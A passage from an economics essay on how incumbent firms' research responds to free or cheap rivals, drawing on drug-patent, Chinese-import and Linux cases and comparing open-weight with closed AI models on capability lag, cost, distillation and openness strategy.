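For every 100 existing projects, companies started an average of 9.9 new ones a year and suspended 4.5. The ruling led exposed companies to start roughly six more and suspend about three fewer. They also bought about 20 percent more projects from other companies. The comparison within the same company is particularly useful because a general improvement in its finances should have affected its other disease categories too.

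Li and colleagues explain the increase with a small model. An old drug earns L, and a new one would earn H. The company chooses the probability q that its research succeeds, at a cost of cq²/2, so each improvement in the odds costs more than the last. If the research fails, a generic maker enters with probability α, and each company then earns M, which is less than half of L. From these assumptions, a company that cannot pay its rival to wait will choose

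q = [H − L + α(L − M)] / c

A company that can pay offers the generic maker M, the amount it would have earned by entering, and keeps L − M. It then chooses

q = [H − L + αM] / c

Because M is less than half of L, the first value of q is always higher. The worked example used figures of 100 for the old product and 130 for the new one. If M is 30, α is one half and c is 100, a company facing no generic threat would choose a 30 percent chance of success. With that threat, it would choose 45 percent if it could pay the generic maker to stay away and 65 percent if it could not. Paying for delay reduces the company's loss if its research fails, so the company has less reason to prevent failure.

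The model assumes that a successful new drug replaces the old one and faces no generic competition. This is reasonable for a large medical advance, but less so when the new drug is only slightly better, because many patients could still use generics of the old drug instead.

### How strong is the evidence from the ruling?

Only 43 companies were exposed in at least one category, and those with approved drugs tended to be larger than the biotechnology companies in the comparison group. The results held when Li and colleagues used only companies with a recently approved drug, and when they matched exposed companies to similar unexposed ones. Exposed and unexposed companies had also followed similar trends before 2013. But Li and colleagues could not see which companies had made or planned to make payments, because most settlements are confidential.

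The FDA introduced a faster review for promising drugs in 2012, and rules for rare-disease drugs changed in 2013. Either change could have encouraged research at about the same time, but this explanation is less likely because exposed companies did not receive more of the special designations under these programmes than other companies did.

Exposed companies' patents also received about 30 percent more citations, and their estimated market value rose by about 10 percent, so the added research probably included more than weak projects. But three years is too short to learn whether many of the new projects became approved drugs.

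Total research spending by exposed companies rose by 13 percent of assets relative to other companies. The size of this increase is uncertain because the comparison group included small biotechnology companies whose spending can change sharply from year to year. The project counts are better evidence because they connect the change to the disease categories under threat.

Exposed companies paid for the research by using cash and borrowing more, whereas drug companies had built up cash and reduced debt after the 1984 act. The increase in research came mainly from companies with relatively little debt or plenty of cash. As at Sun and Nokia, a company needed money as well as an incentive to keep investing while competitors threatened its old product.

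Companies with weak pipelines (few promising drugs in development) started the most new projects, while those with stronger pipelines were more likely to continue existing ones. Branstetter and colleagues found that companies with better records were less likely to retreat. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a company's record and its pipeline are different measures. A company can have launched several successful drugs recently and have little left in development.

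### Did companies do less research while they could still pay?

In a June 2021 draft, Li and colleagues found that before the ruling, companies cut research in response to generic challenges. A company that received a Paragraph IV challenge started 1.13 fewer projects the following year, when the average company started 2.1. It also suspended more of its projects. After the ruling, challenged companies started more projects and suspended fewer.

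The draft's explanation is that a company could pay its challenger to delay its generic and then had less need for a new product. But generic makers tend to challenge profitable drugs, so the companies they challenged may have differed from others in ways that also affected research.

The 2024 revision instead used scheduled losses of exclusivity, which companies and their challengers could influence much less. Before the ruling, companies about to lose exclusivity did not significantly change the number of projects they started or suspended. The evidence that companies increased research after the ruling is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had cut it before.

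The ruling had a different effect on companies new to a disease category. Fewer of them entered the affected categories with new drugs of their own, and they started fewer projects there. Established companies started more, but the total number of new projects did not rise significantly.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why a new company might have stayed out of a category. It could no longer pay to delay generics, so it may have expected them to reduce its profits sooner. Or it may have wanted to avoid stronger competition, since the established companies had increased their efforts there. The study's results cannot show which explanation is correct.

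### Threats that did not come from generics

Drug companies can also lose sales for reasons other than generics, such as safety warnings. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2022) studied how companies responded to safety warnings about drugs already on the market. The companies spent more on research, mainly by buying projects from other companies.

Unlike generic entry, a safety warning reduces the old drug's profit without putting a cheap copy on the market, so a replacement does not have to compete with one. The study is therefore useful evidence about the replacement effect, but it probably overstates companies' willingness to invest when generics are widely available.

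Buying a project also adds less to the industry's research than starting one, because the work might have happened anyway. The buyer may continue work that the seller could not afford, but counting purchases as new research can exaggerate the increase.

Competition from another company's new drug can have the opposite effect. Branstetter and colleagues mention that Vertex and Merck stopped developing hepatitis C drugs because of competition from Gilead. Li and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, who found signs that companies did less research in an area after the FDA gave a rival's drug a "breakthrough" designation. In these cases, companies that had fallen behind tended to withdraw rather than hurry to catch up.

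### Why the studies reach different answers

Part of the disagreement disappears once the results are sorted by what each study measured.

| Level | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Research spending | Rose after the 1984 act and after *Actavis* (Thakor and Lo; Li and colleagues) |
| Company within one market | New early-stage projects | Fell as generics' share grew (Branstetter and colleagues), but rose after *Actavis* (Li and colleagues) |
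| Whole market | New early-stage projects | Fell as generics' share grew (Branstetter and colleagues), with no significant change after *Actavis* (Li and colleagues) |
| Whole industry | Compounds in early development | Rose between 1998 and 2010, with no comparison group (Branstetter and colleagues) |

The results for whole companies and for single markets are compatible, because a company can increase its total research while leaving markets where generics are common. The answer also depends on whether research is measured by spending or by patents, since Thakor and Lo found that companies spent more and received fewer patents.

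The findings in the second row really do conflict. Branstetter and colleagues found that companies moved away from markets with many generics, while Li and colleagues found that they did more research in the disease categories where their own drugs were under threat. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to whether companies could pay generic makers to delay entry. Most of Branstetter and colleagues' data come from years when these deals were common, and the increase in research after *Actavis* came when the deals had become risky. The deals could hardly have affected research in the years just after the 1984 act, because Paragraph IV challenges were still rare.

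This can be only part of the explanation. A company can pay to delay a generic of its own drug, but it cannot stop competing generics of other companies' drugs once the patents on those drugs have expired. Branstetter and colleagues counted all the generics in a market, so their measure included many that no such deal could have delayed.

Timing may explain more of the difference between the studies. Li and colleagues studied companies that were about to lose exclusivity or had recently lost it. These companies had experience with the disease and a profitable drug to replace, and generics had often not yet taken most of that drug's sales. Branstetter and colleagues measured how much of the market generics already had. A company may work hard on a replacement as its own drug's protection ends, then shift its research elsewhere once doctors have several cheap alternatives. Neither study follows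 the same companies through both stages, so this remains a hypothesis.

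## Do larger samples of firms facing cheap rivals show the same pattern?

The incumbents in these histories responded in different ways, and several changed course within a few years.

| Incumbent | What became free or cheap | What it did with research | What else it could sell | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Unix-like servers | Cut it 4% while revenue fell 39%, then by about a fifth after 2006 | Storage, support | Internet crash, then recession |
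| IBM | Unix-like servers | Backed Linux and kept improving AIX | Services, software, mainframes | No separate figures for either system |
| Microsoft (servers) | Server operating systems | Raised it 7% in two years | Desktop Windows, Office | Linux had taken few of its customers |
| Nokia | Phone operating systems | Held phone research steady, then cut it by over 40% | Maps, network equipment | The iPhone and the contest for apps |
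| BlackBerry | Phone operating systems | Raised it 12% as revenue fell 44%, then cut it by over half | Security and car software | The iPhone and the contest for apps |
| Microsoft (browser) | Better free browsers | Moved developers away, then rebuilt the team | Windows, Office, search | Delays to Windows Vista |
| Opera, Microsoft (engines) | Browser engines | Dropped their own and contributed to Chromium | Browser features, search | Web developers neglected small engines |
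| Drug companies | Medicines without patents | Raised total research, but started fewer projects where generics were common | Other patented drugs | The 1984 law also gave new drugs extra protection |

Apart from the drug studies, this is weak evidence, because people remember these cases for the free product's success. Linux won few desktop users, for example, and nobody cites desktop Windows as a commoditized product. If good research can keep a free rival small, these cases leave out the incumbents whose research worked. They also leave out most free products that failed for lack of money or users. Symbian, which Nokia made free before it lost to Android, is an exception.

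The rows are not independent either, because Microsoft appears in three of them and Google paid for two of the free products. Most of the research figures cover many products besides the one under threat.

A better test would use many firms, chosen without regard to how they fared, and measure how much a cheap rival affected each one. The growth of Chinese manufacturing has allowed economists to run such tests.

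### European firms and Chinese imports

China's share of imports into the United States and 12 European countries rose from 5.7 percent in 2000 to 12.4 percent in 2007. It rose fastest in industries such as toys, furniture and footwear, so economists can compare firms in these industries with firms that faced less Chinese competition. Chinese goods were cheap rather than free, and their makers had to cover their costs, so they resemble generic medicines more than Android.

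Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen's *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2015) studied European firms from 1996 to 2007, including 8,480 that had applied for patents. When China's share of imports in a firm's industry rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's patents rose by 3.2 percent. Research spending and productivity also rose. Citations per patent did not fall, so firms were probably not just patenting trivial ideas to keep Chinese competitors from copying them.

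Imports might have grown fastest where European firms were already changing for other reasons. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at clothing and textiles, where Europe removed its quotas on Chinese goods after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Imports of the affected products rose 240 percent on average. The quotas dated from bargaining in the 1950s and 1960s, so they probably did not reflect firms' recent research plans. The estimated effect of Chinese imports on patents was larger in this test than in a simple comparison of the same industries.

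Bankrupt firms drop out of such samples, so the survivors' response could look typical of all firms. When Bloom and colleagues counted bankrupt firms as producing no patents, the increase in patents from a 10-point rise in imports fell from 3.2 to 2.7 percent.

However, an industry can become more innovative even if many of its firms cut back, because weaker firms shrink or close. Bloom and colleagues attributed 13.9 percent of the growth in patents per worker between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Of this, 5.1 percentage points came from firms patenting more. The other 8.8 came from jobs moving to firms with more patents and from firms with few patents closing.

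Bloom and colleagues suggest that some firms innovated because their workers and equipment were "trapped". Skilled employees who made the old product could not easily find equally good work elsewhere, so when Chinese competition made that product unprofitable, the firm gave up little by having them develop a new one. This resembles the replacement effect, except that the firm gives up less production rather than less profit. Industries that paid unusually high wages for similar workers responded more strongly, as this explanation predicts.

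### American firms and Chinese imports

In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues found the opposite among listed American manufacturers between 1991 and 2007. For each percentage point of growth in Chinese imports, measured as a share of the American market for an industry's goods, a firm's patents fell by about 1.4 percent relative to those of less exposed firms. Its research spending fell by about 1 percent and its worldwide sales by 0.8 percent. Firms therefore cut research roughly in line with their business, as Nokia did after 2010.

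Autor and colleagues used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate import growth that came from China rather than from changes in American industry. They got similar results when they used a change in American trade policy in 2000 and the removal of textile quotas, although the quota sample was small and its results were less certain.

Their main result depends on how they treat two industries. Computer patents were already growing quickly before Chinese imports surged, while chemical patents had stagnated. The computer industry also later faced much more Chinese competition. Without an adjustment for these trends, the estimated effect on patents is small and statistically insignificant. The adjustment is reasonable because imports that arrived in the 1990s could hardly have caused a trend that began in the 1970s.

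Autor and colleagues also counted all corporate patents in each field of technology, including those of unlisted companies. That total fell too, so newer or smaller firms did not make up for the decline at listed ones. Patents from universities and governments did not fall in the same way, which makes it less likely that the exposed fields had run out of ideas.

### Is the European result reliable?

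The two studies may disagree partly because of an error in measuring European patents. Many firms had no patents in a given year, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bloom and colleagues added one to every firm's count. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, showed how this could create an apparent effect. The table gives their figures for textile firms.

| Firms | Patents per firm, 2000 | Patents per firm, 2005 | Change | Change after adding one |
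|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to Chinese competition | 0.72 | 0.04 | −94% | −39% |
| Less exposed | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% | −63% |

Patent counts fell for both groups because many recent applications were still pending when the data were collected. The percentage fall was the same, but adding one to each count made it look smaller for the exposed firms, which started with fewer patents.

Bloom and colleagues had also used a method designed for counts with many zeros, which doesn't need this adjustment. Campbell and Mau found coding errors in that test, including that one had still been added to the patent counts. Using the actual counts, they found no significant relationship with Chinese imports. When they also corrected the other errors, the relationship became negative. That last version leaves out detailed industry controls, though Campbell and Mau acknowledged in an earlier draft, *Trade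 Induced Technological Change* (2020), that there is a good case for including them. Their critique is therefore better evidence that Chinese imports had no clear effect on patenting than that they reduced it.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen answered in *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (2021) that the critique concerned only one of their nine results. The others include higher productivity, greater use of computers and the movement of jobs to more advanced firms. But productivity can rise when a firm adopts existing technology, so it is a poor substitute for patents as evidence of frontier investment. The increase in European research spending is more relevant, though it may reflect a limited group of firms. Griffith and Van Reenen point out in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021) that many countries have not required firms to report their research spending.

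### Innovation may rise and then fall as competition grows

Autor and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference, based on an older study of British industry. In it, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, examined 311 companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to patents that others cited often, and measured competition by how little profit its firms made:

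c = 1 − average of [(operating profit − cost of capital) / sales]

If firms earn nothing above their costs, c is 1. After allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, the economists estimated that the number of patents was proportional to

exp(387.5c − 204.6c²)

This curve is an inverted U that peaks where c is about 0.95, meaning that firms keep about 5 percent of sales as profit. About half of the observations were on each side of the peak. The formula implies 36 percent fewer patents than at the peak in an industry with a 10 percent margin, and 44 percent fewer in one with no margin. A fully commoditized product would be close to the no-margin case.

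Aghion and colleagues explain the curve by the technological gap between competitors. The escape-competition effect is strongest when two firms are level, because competition then cuts their current profits most. A firm far behind already earns little, and innovation would only bring it level with the leader, where strong competition would keep its profit low. It therefore has less reason to innovate.

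Competition also affects how many industries have closely matched firms. When competition is weak, matched firms have little reason to pull ahead, so many industries contain close rivals, and more competition encourages innovation. As competition grows stronger, leaders pull ahead faster, leaving more industries with a laggard that competition discourages from innovating. The British data also supported the theory's predictions that the gap between leaders and followers would grow with competition and that the curve would be steeper in industries where firms were closer together.

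The curve kept its shape when the economists looked only at changes in competition caused by privatizations, the European single market and competition rulings, rather than by innovation itself. The curve for research spending had a similar shape but was not statistically significant, because few British firms reported such spending before 1990.

Autor and colleagues cite evidence that American industries have wider gaps between leading and lagging firms than European ones. They speculate that more American firms might therefore be laggards that competition discourages. Campbell and Mau's earlier draft casts some doubt on this by noting that Chinese import levels were not very different in Europe and the United States. But the explanation also depends on the gaps between firms, so similar import levels do not rule it out.

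The curve is less certain than its fame suggests. Griffith, who worked on the original study, and Van Reenen note that profit margins don't measure competition directly, because other forces also affect them. A firm with a successful invention may earn a high margin however many rivals it has. They describe the evidence on competition and innovation as mixed. In their earlier work with Richard Blundell, British industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports went on to innovate more.

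### What earlier research was worth

A company's research can look futile when its sales fall, even if they would have fallen further without it. *Can Innovation Help U.S. Manufacturing Firms Escape Import Competition from China?* (Hombert and Matray, 2016) tested whether research helped by using the research tax credits that 32 American states offered by 2006. Companies with inventors in states with generous credits had built up more research for reasons that had little to do with China.

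A large increase in Chinese imports (one standard deviation) reduced the average firm's annual sales growth by 1.8 percentage points. The loss was 0.9 points smaller for firms in the top quarter by accumulated research than for those in the bottom quarter, a difference equal to half the average effect. The additional research also offset most of the average fall in profitability.

Hombert and Matray compared the product descriptions in companies' annual reports to find out why research protected firms from import competition. As imports grew, firms that had done more research described products increasingly unlike those of other American firms. Research also protected firms better in industries where products already differed more. This suggests that research helps more by making a product hard to replace with a cheap one than by making the same product cheaper to produce.

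The benefit of past research grew with import competition across the full range in the sample, with no sign of an inverted U. This is consistent with the cuts that Autor and colleagues found, because past research can protect a firm's sales even when the firm has too little money for new projects or expects them to lose money.

### Which firms invest and which retreat?

Firms close to the frontier seem less likely to retreat. In the American data, patents fell by 2.4 percent for each point of import growth among firms with below-average capital per worker, but hardly changed among other firms. The evidence from the drug studies is mixed. Companies with recent successes were less likely to retreat, but those with weak pipelines started the most projects after *Actavis*. Being behind may not discourage a firm that still has a profitable product to replace.

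A firm's finances matter too, although the larger samples give only limited support for this. Among American firms with above-average debt, patents fell by 2.9 percent for each point of import growth, compared with 0.9 percent among the rest, but this difference could be due to chance. Cash helped Sun and some drug companies keep investing, while Nokia gave up its phone system even though it had plenty of money.

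Cheap rivals may affect innovation differently from advanced ones because they leave a firm's next product protected. Bloom and colleagues found that imports from rich countries had no significant effect on innovation in Europe. They suggest that Chinese goods mainly reduced the profit from simple products, whereas rivals in rich countries could also compete with a firm's newest products. In the worked example, Chinese competition would put a firm in the middle row, and competition from an equally advanced rival would move it towards the bottom row. The doubts about the European patent data apply here too, but patents gave drug companies similar protection and their research spending rose.

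The import studies do not record whether a firm had a complement to sell, so the evidence on this condition comes mainly from individual cases. Revenue from complements paid for IBM's work on Linux and Google's work on Android and Chrome. But a firm with a complement may still neglect the free product, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer.

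## Are open-weight AI models free substitutes in the way that Linux or a generic drug is?

Open-weight AI models are less exact substitutes than generic drugs and cost much more to run than Linux, but they appear far sooner after the product they compete with. A generic has the same active ingredient as the original drug, while a company that switches from the best closed AI model to the best open one gets a different product, usually about as good as the closed models sold a few months earlier.

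| | Linux | Generic drug | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Good enough for many servers by about 2000 | Bioequivalent to the original | Some months behind the best closed models |
| Cost to the user | Free licence, cheap hardware | Far below the original's price once several makers compete | Free weights, expensive computing |
| Improvements | Many contributors to one code base | None needed | Mostly new training by one developer |
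| Legal delay before copying | None | Usually more than a decade | None |
| Who pays | Hardware, cloud and service companies | Generic makers, from their sales | Technology companies and investors |

### How far behind are the open models?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models, according to the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale. It measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

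The gap shrinks when a new open model appears and then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of the current gap have passed since then. Earlier launches follow no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

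Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it measured each day's gap from the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the earlier model's. In points, the gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

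These averages may understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, included a test that CAISI had kept private. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June.

| Test (score in %) | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
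|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on PortBench, the private one. Tuning may explain only part of the wider gap, because PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for differences. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

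Kimi K3.1 Pro is uneven too. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, reports that it scored 65.7 percent on command-line tasks, almost matching Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. But on rebuilding whole programs it scored 31.5, while closed competitors reached 65.0. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued that open models can look strong while generalizing less well to new problems. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in this claim, but the CAISI and Kimi results fit it.

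Whether the gap is closing depends on the test. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December. Dborin doubted the forecast from the start because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

Britain's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6–7 months in October.

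*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) quotes an older estimate, from a 2024 Epoch report, that put the gap at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Epoch's later and broader index gives an average of three months for the whole period from January 2023 to October 2025, so much of the apparent fall comes from a change of method. All these figures leave out closed models that developers have not released.

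A lag of a few months matters only to customers who need the newest abilities. Linux took over web servers without matching commercial Unix in every respect. Similarly, an open model can take over routine work, such as sorting customer emails, while closed developers keep the customers with harder problems.

### A free model still needs expensive chips

Most users pay a company to run an open model for them, and at the frontier this costs about as much as using a closed one. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens the customer sends and $10 per million the model writes. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that these prices are the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5.

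Prices per token can mislead, because some models generate far more tokens than others to complete the same task. Taboga therefore also compared the cost of running each model on the same set of tests in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of all tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
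| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 cost 29 percent less to test than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was half as fast. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the saving per task at about 10 percent ($0.94 against $1.04). The cheapest model in the table is closed. Less capable models offer much larger savings, and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task.

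Open weights limit how much anyone can charge above cost. Taboga notes that any company could rent chips and offer R1, so no single seller could set the price. The same kind of competition makes generics cheap when many companies produce them. But a pill costs very little to make, whereas every answer from an AI model uses computing power.

Linux saved Unix customers money mainly by letting them buy cheaper machines, but a large open model needs the same kind of chips as a closed one. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, 175 times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has.

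### Have customers switched?

The best evidence that customers treat open and closed models as substitutes comes from online marketplaces. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two 2025 studies, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, which found that open models cost 70 to 90 percent less than closed models of similar ability. Demirer and colleagues also found that open and closed models' shares of one marketplace moved with their relative prices and capabilities, so some customers do switch. But a marketplace that offers many models probably attracts people who find switching easy, so these results may not apply to a large company with a long contract.

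If customers could get equally good models for a tenth to a third of the price, closed developers should have lost most of their business, but they have not. Test scores may miss qualities customers care about, such as reliability, speed or a seller they trust with their data.

Björkegren's own study examined 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. It found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by a similar amount around open ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, but bond yields don't show which customers switched or how much developers then spent on research.

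Total use of AI models has grown fast enough for both open-weight and closed models to gain. Taboga reports that use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after R1, while use of closed models also kept growing. Similarly, Unix sellers' shipments rose in the late 1990s even as Linux took a larger share of the market.

The pressure may now be greater. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's success. It puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion.

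Switching models is technically easy for many applications. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro with a general tool that works with any service using OpenAI's request format. Changing server software in the early 2000s usually took much more work. Capacity can be a greater obstacle. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it could not serve them all.

### Who improves an open model?

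Outside programmers improve Linux directly, but Jamison and Yu (2026) point out in *Competing for the Future of AI* that such programmers usually help an AI model only indirectly. The programmers adapt the model for their own purposes, and its owner can learn from their data and applications when training the next version.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026. A derivative might be a Qwen model with extra training on legal documents, or a compressed version for a phone. Most of this work makes a model more useful for a particular job but, unlike repairs to Linux, isn't combined into a better general version. The count also doesn't show how many people use each derivative.

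Outsiders generally cannot rebuild an open model from what its developer publishes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate this weakness.

Still, developers of open-weight models share more than weights. DeepSeek published an account of how it trained R1 to reason, including an estimate that the computing for this stage cost only about $294,000. Moonshot released a technical document with Kimi K3. Other developers can copy such methods without repeating the failed experiments that led to them.

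Kimi K3.1 Pro is also evidence that a better model doesn't always have to be trained from scratch. Moonshot started from the same base as Kimi K3 and greatly increased the later training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A rival with enough chips could try something similar with the published weights, if the licence allows it. But somebody eventually has to pay for a new base model, and Moonshot trained this one alone.

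Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its cost to the developer. They conclude that developers must expect to gain later, when outside work on one AI model helps them improve the next. That conclusion is partly an assumption, because Jamison and Yu chose the costs in their economic model so that companies' actual decisions would be the most profitable ones. Under this method, a company that released its weights by mistake or for publicity would appear to expect large future gains.

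### How long does a lead last?

No law gives an AI developer a period of exclusivity like a drug company's. The developer can keep its weights secret, but it has to sell the model's answers, and competitors can learn from those. In distillation, a competitor sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering good answers through trial and error. The resulting model may be weak on problems unlike those in its training set, which is one explanation for the uneven results of open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results on advanced hacking tasks.

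OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models, but this rule is difficult to enforce against a foreign company or one that buys access under other names. Since launching o1 in 2024, OpenAI has also shown users only a summary of its models' reasoning, which gives imitators less to copy. The surest protection is not to sell the model at all, and Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, partly for competitive reasons. Taboga considers it unsettled how well this kind of imitation, called distillation, works and how much it costs.

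A simple calculation shows how much of a lead a developer needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $600 million to train and earns $150 million a month, after running costs, until an open model matches it. Then

months of lead needed = training cost / monthly profit = 600 / 150 = 4

With a three-month lead, the developer recovers $450 million and loses $150 million. With a six-month lead, it makes a $300 million profit.

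This assumes that all the profit disappears as soon as an open model catches up, which is too pessimistic if some customers stay. Suppose the developer still earns $30 million a month from them until it replaces the model after a year. The lead it needs, L, now satisfies

150L + 30(12 − L) = 600

so L is two months. If the next model costs $1.2 billion to train and earns no more, L rises to seven. Rising training costs can therefore make a lead too short even when open models take just as long to catch up as before.

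Published estimates of real training costs are old. Taboga quotes about $79 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By the simpler formula, a three-month lead would have covered these costs if it had earned a profit of $26 million a month for GPT-4 and $64 million a month for Gemini. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's current revenue at more than $5 billion a month. Much of that has to pay for staff, research on future models and serving customers, but at this scale even a short lead could pay for a very expensive training run.

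Whether a developer should hurry depends partly on how open rivals catch up. If they do it by distilling a model after its release, a developer that delays the launch by a month also delays the copying by a month, and its lead is just as long. If they develop their models independently, a month's delay shortens the lead by a month. They probably do both, so a month's delay would shorten the lead by less than a month.

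### Who pays for the free models?

Some companies that release open weights, including Nvidia, Amazon, Alibaba and Meta, make their money elsewhere. Like IBM with Linux, they can afford to give models away as long as this helps the rest of their business.

Companies that release open-weight models can also stop doing so or keep their best models closed. Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Epoch AI lists two of Alibaba's stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through paid access. Google and OpenAI have released the weights of only their weaker models.

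Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer other sources of money, because AI models are their main business. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, although it had doubled every year since 2022. Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at about $65 billion in July. Moonshot was reportedly planning to list at a valuation of around $30 billion. Companies like these can raise money for new models while investors are enthusiastic, but they would struggle to fund them from current sales if that enthusiasm faded.

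Moonshot's prices suggest that it already needs more revenue. It charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, up from $4 for the previous model, but then cut the price by a third for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing its weights limits what it can charge, because other companies can run the same models unless the licence prevents them.

Linux can lose a sponsor without falling behind, but if Moonshot stopped releasing models, developers of closed models would face less competition until another company trained a replacement.

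### When does openness pay?

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* examines how open a developer would choose to be. Its economic model has two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a fee and decides how much to share, from documentation to downloadable weights. Another company, such as the maker of a programming assistant, invests in adapting the AI model for its own customers. In the second period, a rival developer arrives, and the assistant's maker decides whether to switch.

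Greater openness has two opposing effects. It makes the first model easier to adapt, so the assistant's maker uses it more and learns how to get good results from it, which gives the maker a reason to stay. But some of what the developer shares, such as tools and settings, also makes the rival's model easier to adapt. How open the developer should be depends on how quickly the assistant's maker gains experience.

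| Value of experience with the model | Developer's strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Harvest" | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Higher | "Defend" | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Highest | "Dominate" | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. A developer following the "Dominate" strategy charges little at first because it expects to keep the customer. If the law makes the rival's model so easy to adopt that the customer will leave anyway, the developer has no reason to keep its fee low and raises it. The customer may then invest less in adapting the model, even though adaptation has become easier. The economists call this an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is just as useful with the rival's model.

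Subsidies can have a similar effect. If the government pays part of the customer's fee, a developer that would have followed the "Dominate" strategy may switch to "Defend", raise its fee by more than the subsidy and share less.

In this economic model, the investment is the customer's spending on adapting an AI model. The quality of the developers' underlying AI models is fixed, so the results do not predict whether openness would make anyone spend more or less on training a better one. The developer also collects a fee even when its AI model is fully open. This fits Alibaba, which charges for hosting its models, better than a developer whose weights customers run themselves without paying a fee.

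### Which companies lose when a new open model appears?

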